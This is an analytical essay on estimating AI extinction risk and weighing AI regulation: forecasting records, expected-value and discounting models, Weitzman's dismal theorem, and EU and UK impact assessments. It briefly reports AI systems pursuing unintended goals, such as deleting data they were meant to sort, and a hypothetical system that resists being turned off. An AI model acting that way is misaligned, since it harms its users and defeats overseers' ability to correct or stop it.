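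Tokson also argues that history can inform estimates of extinction risk. A forecaster can split the probability of extinction into parts, estimate each from relevant precedents, and multiply the results. AI already exceeds human ability in some areas, which is evidence about whether it will do so in general. Existing systems sometimes pursue goals their developers did not intend. For example, one that was supposed to sort data deleted it all instead. As precedent for extinction itself, Tokson points to the many species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out.

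The method works better for the first two parts than for the third. Suppose the chance of building such an AI is between 50% and 95%, the chance that its goals conflict with ours is between 5% and 60%, and the chance that this ends in extinction is between 1% and 50%. The product ranges from 0.025% to 28.5%. Most of the spread comes from the last step, for which the precedents are animals that could not negotiate, retaliate or switch anything off. Splitting the event up shows which question researchers should study but does not produce a reliable overall probability.

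Multiplying probabilities can also introduce errors. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. A candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next, so the chances at later stages should have been higher.

Tokson bases the case for regulation on a precautionary rule, not on the total. The rule requires only a non-trivial chance of catastrophe, which Tokson supports with a survey in which most AI experts put the probability of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. The median estimate among the tournament's AI experts was 3%, so whether most experts see a risk of at least 10% depends on which experts are asked and how.

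Some forecasters defend giving numbers because it makes them accountable. Everyone in the debate makes predictions, including people who call a risk "negligible", but readers interpret such words very differently. If a forecaster says 1%, others can measure how accurate that was, at least on questions about the near future. For example, readers will be able to compare the FBI's reported cybercrime losses for 2028 with the panel's median forecasts of $35 billion if AI progresses slowly and $50 billion if it progresses rapidly.

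Numbers do not always make communication clearer. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her estimate of AI doom was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would not use that label for anyone whose estimate was more than about a thousandth of hers.

The most damaging reply is that unreliable numbers do not support inaction either. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation, so their objections to such forecasts apply to it. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A reader asked why governments should not also require policies to be worthwhile if the risk is high. If nobody knows the probability, there is no obvious reason to test a policy only on the assumption that the risk is low.

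### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on the tournament's shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, 38 out of 172. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

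Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and AI experts had given 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave 24.6%. The four errors were correlated, since anyone who underestimated AI in general would have made all of them. The forecasters overestimated progress in at least one other technology, expecting clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did.

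Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached a similar result for the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

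The institute's own panel had a similar experience in a survey that began on 20 April 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the experts' median prediction that, by the end of the year, AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a new model reached 3.1 hours.

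Forecasts for one year ahead have sometimes been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles in the cyber models, where forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%.

This record is good evidence about forecasts of AI capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts as useful for policy if the question measures something that matters outside a test. The record is weaker evidence about forecasts of catastrophe, because catastrophe also depends on whether people misuse AI systems or lose control of them, and on how well people respond. Forecasters who were wrong about benchmarks were not necessarily wrong about effects on society. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected no large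 change in economic output or employment by now.

The panel's answers give a rough idea of how much evidence of faster progress should change an estimate of catastrophe risk. Suppose someone considers only the slow and rapid scenarios and uses the experts' risk estimates of 2% and 10% by 2100, respectively. If they give rapid progress a 20% chance, the overall risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If they raise that chance to 60% because of the recent record, the risk becomes 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%. This increase is considerable but small compared with the disagreement between forecasters about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

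To test that disagreement, the tournament's organisers ran a follow-up survey asking participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which left the two groups a factor of six apart. The questions resolved so far give little reason to believe one group over the other, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk.

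## Expected value when the worst outcomes are extreme

Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will kill 34 million Americans, a tenth of the population, within the next decade. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that three US agencies valued a statistical life at about $12 million in 2021. At a slightly higher value of $13 million, the loss would be 34 million × $13 million = $442 trillion, or more than 15 years of US national income, which is about $29 trillion a year. Multiplying the loss by 1% gives an expected loss of $4.4 trillion.

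If the probability is 0.1%, the expected loss is $442 billion, or 1.5% of a year's income. At 10%, it is $44 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. A $1 trillion programme that removed the danger would not be worth its cost at 0.1%, but would be well worth it at 1% or 10%. The AI experts' estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 forecasting tournament covered most of this range.

No real programme is likely to remove the danger entirely, but even cutting the probability from 1% to 0.9% would be worth $442 billion.

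### Why the value of a life does not scale up

Nobody could pay $442 trillion. The value of a statistical life is estimated from how people value small risks of death, often around one in 10,000. At $13 million per statistical life, avoiding such a risk is worth $1,300, which many people can afford, but few people have $13 million to spend on avoiding certain death.

The expected loss of $4.4 trillion is easier to defend, because an analyst can reach it without the $442 trillion figure. A 1% chance that a tenth of the population dies gives each American a 0.1% chance of dying. At $13 million per statistical life, removing that risk is worth $13,000 to each person, and 340 million people would together pay $4.4 trillion. But if the catastrophe is 10% likely, each person's risk is 1%, and the same method gives $130,000 per person, which is more than the average income per person.

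People would stop paying before that point, because each dollar they give up hurts more than the last. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. Jones also assumes that an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable when a person's consumption halves. If people had to pay out of a single year's consumption, these assumptions imply that the share w they would give up to avoid a risk of death δ satisfies

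w ÷ (1 − w) = 180 × δ.

The table compares this with simply multiplying the risk by the value of a life:

| Risk of death | Payment by simple multiplication, as a share of a year's consumption | Payment allowing for limited means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 180% | 64% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,800% | 95% |

The two methods agree for the small risks that economists study and then separate quickly.

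Simple multiplication can also understate the loss. It counts only each person's own risk of dying, but survivors would also lose relatives, employers and perhaps a working government. The manner of death can matter too. Shulman and Thornley note that the EPA and the UK Treasury have recommended higher values for reducing cancer risks than accident risks, because cancer is usually a worse way to die, and they suggest treating deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic similarly.

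### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The example used a disaster of one size, but a hazard can usually cause losses of many sizes. Suppose a $1 billion loss has a probability of 10%, and each loss ten times larger is one-fifth as likely. The $1 billion loss adds $100 million to the expected loss, a $10 billion loss adds $200 million, and a $100 billion loss adds $400 million. Each step adds twice as much as the one before, so the total has no limit unless something caps the damage. If each larger loss were one-twentieth as likely, the contributions would halve each time and the total would approach $200 million. The expected loss therefore depends on how fast the probabilities fall among events that nobody has observed.

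Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved that ordinary statistical reasoning can produce an expected loss without limit. Weitzman called the result the "dismal theorem". It relies on three assumptions:

- Analysts have to estimate how widely outcomes vary from a finite number of observations, and nothing they knew beforehand firmly rules out a very wide spread.
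- An extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing.
- Nobody can set an upper bound on the damage.

The first assumption gives the analyst's probabilities a "fat tail", meaning that the chance of an extreme outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets worse. This happens even if the true distribution is a bell curve, because the analyst doesn't know how wide the curve is. Under the assumption Jones uses, an extra unit of consumption becomes 100 times more valuable each time consumption falls by a factor of ten, from a tenth of its present level to a hundredth and then a thousandth. The probability also falls at each step, but by a smaller and smaller factor, so eventually the value rises faster than the probability falls. With more observations, this happens only for more extreme disasters, but no finite number of observations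 prevents it.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should sacrifice almost everything today to have a little more after a disaster. Weitzman did not recommend this, and he kept the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, tied to something like the value of a statistical life for a whole civilisation. If that value is 100 years of consumption per person, the analysis has to include disasters that destroy up to 99% of consumption, and if it is 1,000 years, up to 99.9%. The recommendation can therefore depend heavily on this value, which nobody knows how to measure.

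#### Nordhaus's reply

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus first objected to the assumption that having nothing to consume is infinitely bad. Under that assumption, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth is one in 10^1,000,000. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention is very expensive.

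Nordhaus also argued that the tail has to be very fat for the theorem to apply. He examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half made up 1.1% of the observations. From the distribution of these falls, he estimated that the theorem would apply only if people's aversion to risk, on the scale economists use, were at least 4. Weitzman and Jones both use 2. The data are useful evidence about wars and commodity crashes, but much weaker evidence about a disaster that strikes every country at once, because the countries Nordhaus studied could still trade with others and receive aid.

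His third objection, that the theorem contains no policies, matters most to a regulator. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would make the expected loss enormous under every option and would not affect which one to choose. Similarly, however terrible an AI catastrophe would be, it should not count in favour of a rule that could neither prevent it nor make it less likely.

Weitzman had answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He accepted that scientists might find an upper limit for global warming, but argued that the harm would still be limited only by the value of civilisation, which is a larger and vaguer number. He added that Nordhaus used the same kind of formula for the value of consumption in his own climate models. *Testing the dismal theorem* later applied a statistical test to estimates of climate damage from three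 models. The estimates from two models did not support the theorem, while those from the third did at low discount rates.

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a list of other possible catastrophes, although his intuition in 2009 was that climate change was more worrying. An analyst who gives human extinction a finite value avoids an infinite expected loss but still has to choose that value. Nordhaus illustrates a practical check with a building code for an earthquake zone. The analyst plans for the worst earthquake expected in 100 years, then 1,000, then 10,000, and sees whether the required distance from the fault stabilizes. An AI regulator could likewise repeat an analysis with rarer and rarer disasters. If the best rule keeps changing, the expected value depends on the rarest disaster the analyst included.

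### How much extinction risk would growth justify?

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In the simplest version of the problem, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises his result that the growth is worth the risk only if people's utility is close to logarithmic in consumption or they expect AI to lengthen their lives considerably.

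A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose people have 40 years left to live and consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI. If a remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, each year of it is worth 180 ÷ 40 = 4.5 years of consumption. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of a year. Over the 40 years, the average year is worth 4.90 without AI and 6.41 with it. Taking the gamble is exactly as good as refusing it when the risk is 1 − 4.90 ÷ 6.41, or about 24%, so this is the largest acceptable risk.

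In the paper on spending, Jones assumes that each doubling of consumption adds only half as much to the value of a year as the previous one. The averages are then 4.81 and 5.24, and the largest acceptable risk falls to about 8%. Because the gains keep halving, even unlimited wealth could not raise the value of a year above 5.5.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more, because additional years do not lose value the way additional purchases do. If AI also doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the acceptable risk would be about 55% under the second assumption and 71% with logarithmic utility. Jones calls it surprising that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

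These percentages are not a recommendation. The calculation leaves out everyone born later. It also assumes that the whole population shares the gains, that the longer lives are certain, and that the only alternative is never to have the technology. If a slower route led to the same medicines with less danger, the two routes should be compared with each other.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare futures in which AI takes over the main decisions in society. They find that a planner acting for humanity, with what they consider a realistic level of risk aversion, would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction and might forgo the technology if some of that risk remained. The prospect of enormous wealth can persuade the planner to accept the remaining risk only if the value of a year of life can rise without limit, as it does with logarithmic utility.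 Even then, the planner would pay heavily for safety.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones's later paper assumes that society will develop AI anyway and asks how much it should spend on making AI safer. Spending an amount x leaves an extinction risk of

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% over ten years and φ is one-half. Jones sets α so that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

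| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 0.1% | 0 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Spending drops to zero at a 0.1% risk because even the first dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit. Adjusted for the ten-year wait, the rest of a person's life is worth about 120 years of consumption. Removing half of a 1% risk is therefore worth 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 60% of a year's GDP. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar then brings benefits of 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = $3. When the risk is ten times smaller, it brings 30 cents.

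Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, although he does not claim this was the right amount.

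The simulations support substantial spending only if the range of inputs is reasonable. Jones draws the initial risk evenly from between zero and 2%, so only one simulation in 20 has a risk below 0.1%. A sceptic would consider a risk that low far more likely. The assumed effectiveness of spending is even harder to justify, because nobody has observed how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces extinction risk. The 8.1% is also an average of the best spending levels for a government that knows the inputs in each simulation, and that average may not be best for a government that doesn't know them.

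#### Shulman and Thornley's package

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with the methods US agencies already use. They consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the coming century to derive a chance of about 1.85% per decade of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. They assume the package lowers this chance by 0.1 percentage points.

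Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people. If Americans died at the same rate, the package would prevent at least 181,500 American deaths on average. Shulman and Thornley value each prevented death at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, which gives $1.27 trillion. They assume that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits come after ten years. Discounting at 7% leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. They think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per prevented death and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

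The least certain part of the estimate is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds consistent with present evidence and proposing that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That is plausible but hard to check, and if the reduction were half as large, the benefit would fall from $646 billion to $323 billion, less than the package's $400 billion cost. The pandemic measures have better support than the AI measures, because AI has caused no comparable disaster from which to estimate the benefits. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

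The analysis of the package also provides little evidence about AI regulation in particular. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, about $300 billion is for protection against biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. A package can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even if one part would fail alone. The AI part pays for research and policy work, which need not delay any product. A rule that slowed AI development would have the additional cost of making people wait for the benefits.

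### When forgone benefits reverse the answer

Suppose a licensing rule would halve the risk in the opening example, cost $100 billion to run and delay new AI systems by a year. There is an even chance that those systems would produce medicines that prevent 100,000 American deaths a year. On average, the delay then costs 50,000 lives, or $650 billion. The rule's benefit is half of $4.42 trillion, or $2.21 trillion. The table shows the net result, without discounting, and three changes that reverse it:

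| Case | Catastrophe risk reduced | Medicines delayed | Other losses and costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk, one-year delay | $2,210 billion | $650 billion | $100 billion | $1,460 billion |
| 0.1% risk, one-year delay | $221 billion | $650 billion | $100 billion | −$529 billion |
| 1% risk, four-year delay | $2,210 billion | $2,600 billion | $100 billion | −$490 billion |
| 1% risk, one-year delay, weaker defence against a pandemic | $2,210 billion | $650 billion | $1,868 billion | −$308 billion |

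In the last case, the delayed systems would have lowered the chance of an equally deadly pandemic by 0.4 percentage points. This is also a small, disputed probability multiplied by $442 trillion, so it should be treated the same way as the first.

The same calculation should include slower growth. Losing 1% of national income for one year would cost about $290 billion, which would not change the sign in any row, but a lasting fall in the growth rate could. Faster progress might also reduce the total danger. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to endanger itself but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety. It could then be safer to get through this period quickly. The argument depends on safety improving faster than new dangers appear, and whether it will is one of the main disputes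 about AI.

### Discounting and future generations

Discounting reduces the expected cost of a distant disaster far more than that of a near one. A 1% chance of losing $442 trillion ten years from now has an expected cost of $3.3 trillion today at a 3% discount rate and $2.2 trillion at 7%. If the loss would come in 100 years, the expected cost is $230 billion at 3% and $5 billion at 7%. For an AI catastrophe within the next decade or two, a tenfold disagreement about the probability therefore matters much more than the choice between the two official rates.

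In its comments on the 2023 draft of Circular A-4, LawAI, a legal research organisation, proposed a discount rate of zero for some irreversible harms. Discounting usually assumes that people can invest a resource today and have more of it later, which is impossible with something that has been permanently destroyed. But at a zero rate, a permanent benefit of even one dollar a year eventually adds up to more than any finite cost.

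The UK's discount rate includes an allowance for a catastrophe that would wipe out the returns from every government project. This makes sense for a bridge, which would have no value if nobody survived to use it. It works less well for a policy that makes the catastrophe less likely, because a greater danger raises the discount rate and so lowers the value of future protection. An analyst of such a policy should model the danger directly and remove it from the rate.

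Counting people who are not yet alive generally favours caution. A patient with a year to live would die if a cure arrived two years late, while someone born in 2100 would barely notice the delay but would never exist if humanity died out. In Jones's model, including one future generation the size of today's population nearly doubles the optimal amount of spending. Some spending is justified even without counting future people. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the years of life their package would save belong to Americans already alive, and that those years alone are worth $517 billion.

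They also warn against giving full weight to everyone who might ever live. They want governments to follow ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and to pay for projects that mainly help the distant future only as far as present citizens are willing. A government that gave full weight to all possible future people would accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as building sealed underground colonies or cutting pensions and medical care to pay for protection, and voters would not support this for long.

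### Is this Pascal's wager?

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God's existence is very unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in arguments that any chance of extinction outweighs every other concern, because extinction would prevent all future lives and so be unimaginably bad.

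The criticism is fair for some calculations. If each life is valued at $13 million, a trillion future lives are worth $13 quintillion, so reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would justify spending $13 billion. Nobody could show that a programme had such a small effect, or that it had not slightly raised the risk instead. Nordhaus's asteroid example shows the same fault in a formula that treats ruin as infinitely bad.

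The calculations by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley are different because they use finite values and their recommendations change with the probabilities. In Jones's model, the optimal spending is zero at a risk of 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package fails the cost-benefit test on its most cautious assumptions if it reduces the risk by half as much. A simple test for a Pascal's wager is to make the probability a thousand times smaller. If the recommendation stays the same, it depends only on the size of the imagined harm.

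Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection does not involve infinities. They point out that with billions of lives at stake, even an estimated 1% chance of catastrophe would support drastic measures such as stopping AI development. The objection depends on their doubts about such estimates, since a well-supported 1% chance of billions of deaths would justify drastic measures. A regulator who shares those doubts can instead start from the cost of a rule and ask how likely the catastrophe would have to be to justify the rule.

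## Break-even analysis and the benefits that official assessments leave uncounted

Break-even analysis starts from an estimate of what a rule would cost. The European Commission and the UK government have both published such estimates for AI rules. Their analysts quantified the hours that companies would spend on compliance, but almost none of the harm that the rules would prevent.

### The European Union's AI Act

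When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it published an impact assessment of five options, from a voluntary label for trustworthy systems to binding requirements for all AI. It preferred binding requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as some recruitment software, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

For the European Commission's cost estimate, analysts listed the tasks that the requirements would create, estimated how many hours each would take for an average AI system, and multiplied the hours by a standard wage. Work on data would cost €2,763, record-keeping €4,390 and information for users €3,627, a little over €10,000 in all. Companies would do about a third of this work anyway, so the extra cost would be €6,000 to €7,000 per system. The Commission put this at 4–5% of the €170,000 average development cost, although it is about 3.5% to 4.1%.

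Investment in AI in the EU was expected to reach at most €65 billion in 2025, so the requirements would cost about €3 billion if they covered every system. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk, which reduced the total to between €100 million and €500 million. Outside inspections of some systems would add about €100 million. These totals exclude human oversight, which would cost the companies using AI €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each system that needed it.

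The result depends heavily on the share of systems classed as high-risk, and lawmakers had not yet settled the list of those systems. If the share were 30%, compliance would cost up to about €1 billion. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, pointed out that the true proportion was unknown, according to the Commission's supporting study.

The benefits have no figures. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) reproduces a table from the draft assessment that lists four benefits: fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, more trust and legal certainty, wider use of AI, and more beneficial applications. Each is marked "Not quantifiable" or "Not directly quantifiable". The first label means that calculation is impossible, as with the economic value of avoiding a rights violation. The second means that calculation would require much more data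 or a large number of assumptions. In the final assessment, the analysts described these benefits in words and scored the options with plus signs.

The Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, rejected the first draft, partly because the costs for small companies were unclear. It approved the second in March 2021 but still wanted to know where the cost figures came from. It did not ask the Commission in either opinion to estimate how much harm the Act would prevent. Officials who expect this kind of review have good reason to spend their time on the costs.

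The European Commission did not estimate catastrophic harm either. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) lists risks to safety, security and fundamental rights, but has no separate category for disasters that affect a whole society. The full assessment mentions that failures in software that runs critical utilities could have severe consequences, but does not estimate how likely such failures are or how much damage they would do.

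A footnote in the full assessment cites an estimate by European Parliament researchers that a common EU framework for AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030, compared with separate national rules. The Commission left this figure out of its comparison of the options. The estimate covers only economic growth, so including it would not have put a value on the harm avoided.

#### How reliable were the costs?

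Other analysts soon disputed the cost figures. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) notes that the Commission took most of its figures from the supporting study but excluded some categories of cost. The UK government later quoted the study's range for 2025 as €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion, several times the Commission's own figures.

One of the largest disputed costs was a quality management system, the documented procedures a company uses to control how it designs and tests its products. ITIF (2021), an American think tank, argued that the Act would restrict AI development and impose significant costs on European businesses and consumers. Its Center for Data Innovation warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for a single high-risk product. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank whose study supplied the numbers, replied that this figure was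 too high. It had estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, and only a company without one would pay the full amount.

CEPS was right that €400,000 is not a typical cost. But start-ups are the companies most likely to lack a quality management system, and Voss warned that the expense could keep new companies out of the market. An average cost per system does not show this effect, because a sum that is minor for a large manufacturer could stop a small company from launching a product.

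### The United Kingdom's three options

In March 2023, the UK government compared three ways of regulating AI with doing nothing. Existing regulators could follow a set of principles voluntarily, or the law could oblige them to take the principles into account, with support from a central team. The third option was a new AI regulator with requirements like those in the EU's proposal. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) gives these totals over ten years, discounted at 3.5%:

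| Option | Costs | Benefits | Net benefits | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary principles | £203.4 million | £35.9 million | −£167.6 million | Low |
| Legal duty on existing regulators (preferred) | £387.0 million | £35.9 million | −£351.1 million | Medium |
| New regulator with EU-style requirements | £7,566.7 million | £56.7 million | −£7,510.1 million | High |

The only benefit with a monetary value is extra profit for AI companies, on the theory that regulation makes people trust AI more and so buy more of it. Experts estimated that the preferred option would raise trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The analysts assumed that 40% of this would affect how risky people think AI products are, and that each point of perceived risk changes purchases by 12%. With £11.2 billion of sales and a 10% profit margin, the gain in 2023 is

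0.05 × 0.40 × 0.12 × £11.2 billion × 0.10 = £2.7 million.

A small allowance for increased data sharing brings this to £2.8 million. The 12% comes from research on online shopping, and the department rated it as weak evidence.

The reduction in harm, which was a main reason for regulating, is rated only as "low", "medium" or "high", so it adds nothing to the totals. Based on the totals alone, the government should have done nothing, but the department preferred the second option because it thought this best balanced reducing risks against limiting the burden on companies.

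#### One harm that could change the total

The assessment includes a rough estimate for one harm, workplace discrimination, but the department left it out of the totals. A 2018 study estimated that this discrimination cost the UK economy £127 billion. If AI caused 1% of that cost and regulation prevented a tenth of AI's share, the benefit would be £127 billion × 0.01 × 0.1 = £127 million, which the department rounded to £100 million.

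The department could not say what period the £127 billion covered, because the study was no longer online. If it was a yearly cost, the benefit over ten years would be worth about £1.1 billion after discounting, and the preferred option would have a net benefit of about £700 million instead of a loss of £351 million. If it was the total for a decade, the option would still make a loss. The 1% and the tenth are also guesses. These estimates are a poor basis for a decision, but the official totals count the benefit as zero, which is almost certainly wrong too.

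Like the Commission, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology left catastrophe out of its totals, although it discussed the subject more openly. Its assessment describes how a future system with general human-level abilities might threaten human survival, either because someone programmed it to do something devastating or because it pursued a useful goal by destructive means and resisted being turned off. The department also acknowledged that such systems could greatly improve society, though it left that benefit out of the totals too, and concluded that the government should prepare for both possibilities.

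The cost estimates are also weakly supported. The department rated its confidence in each assumption as green, amber or red. It gave red ratings to its assumptions about the share of companies that would act on the rules and what lighter rules would cost them, and listed the source for both as "No evidence to support this estimate". The estimate of £387.0 million and the "medium" reduction in harm both rest largely on judgement, although the first looks far more precise.

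### The complaint from the other side

*Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), which the UK government commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics for its assessment, concludes that the benefits of preventing harm cannot yet be quantified. It also warns that it may underestimate the costs, because AI companies tend to be unusually productive, other industries depend on their products, and the model leaves out any effect on research and development. According to the annexes, the EU's supporting study calculated only compliance costs and left out effects such as bans on AI products and higher prices for consumers.

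Levine's main objection to AI rules is that they prevent innovation. In *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Levine argues that the long-run cost of a rule consists of the products and discoveries that never appear because of it. Companies can report their legal spending, but not the lost sales of products that nobody developed.

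These losses could easily exceed the cost of compliance. Levine cites projections by banks that AI could raise world output by 2% to 10% within a few years. A 2% gain in the United States' $29 trillion national income would be $580 billion a year, so a rule that delayed one-hundredth of that gain for a year would cost $5.8 billion. But the projections are uncertain, and nobody has measured what share of the gain a particular rule would delay.

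Society does not always lose when a rule keeps a product off the market. The European Commission gives the example of recruitment software that would be profitable only if its supplier did not have to prevent it from discriminating against women. An analyst who counted the lost sales as a cost of the rule, but left out the benefit of preventing discrimination because it could not be quantified, would make a sensible rule look wasteful.

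Official assessments therefore count costs more fully than harms prevented, but the costs they count are mostly those that companies could find in their own accounts. They omit both the disasters that a rule prevents and the inventions that it discourages, because nobody observes either. Without some idea of the relative size of these omissions, we cannot tell whether the published totals are biased for or against regulation.

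### Working backwards from the cost

Break-even analysis accounts for an uncounted benefit without first estimating it. The analyst calculates how large or how likely the benefit would have to be for a regulation to be worth its cost, then judges whether that is plausible. OMB's Circular A-4 recommends this method to US agencies when they cannot quantify important benefits or costs.

The Commission's highest estimate for the cost of compliance and inspections under the EU's AI Act was €600 million a year, or about €1.33 for each of the EU's 450 million residents. The Act breaks even if the average resident would pay that much for safer and fairer AI. The figure rises to €7.33 if the cost is €3.3 billion, the top of the supporting study's range, and forgone innovation would raise it further. Even so, a few euros per person is easier to judge than the label "not quantifiable".

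A possible catastrophe requires a probability. Let p be the yearly chance of the catastrophe without the rule, L the loss it would cause, and r the fraction of the chance that the rule removes. The rule then lowers the chance by p × r, and its expected benefit is p × r × L a year. If the rule costs C a year, it pays when

p × r × L > C, or p > C ÷ (r × L).

Suppose a safety-testing rule costs $1 billion a year and removes one-fifth of the chance of a $1 trillion loss. The break-even probability is $1 billion ÷ (0.2 × $1 trillion) = 0.5% a year. At that level, the rule cuts the chance from 0.5% to 0.4%, and that 0.1-percentage-point reduction is worth $1 billion. A constant 0.5% annual chance amounts to about 4.9% over a decade.

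The regulator no longer needs a precise probability. Two advisers who put the chance at 1% and 4% a year should both support the rule if they accept the other figures.

### The number nobody has measured

The break-even probability is only as reliable as the figures behind it, and the least certain is usually r, the share of the risk that the rule removes. The table shows how much it matters for a rule that costs $1 billion a year:

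| Share of the risk that the rule removes | Break-even chance of a $1 trillion loss | Break-even chance of a $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% a year | 0.02% a year |
| 20% | 0.5% a year | 0.05% a year |
| 10% | 1% a year | 0.1% a year |
| 5% | 2% a year | 0.2% a year |
| 1% | 10% a year | 1% a year |
| 0.1% | 100% a year | 10% a year |

A regulator can often estimate a rule's cost, C, to within a factor of a few, but even the order of magnitude of r, the share of the risk that the rule removes, may be in dispute. If a rule costs $1 billion a year and removes only 0.1% of the risk of a $1 trillion loss, it cannot pay for itself by reducing that risk alone unless the loss would otherwise be certain to happen within the year.

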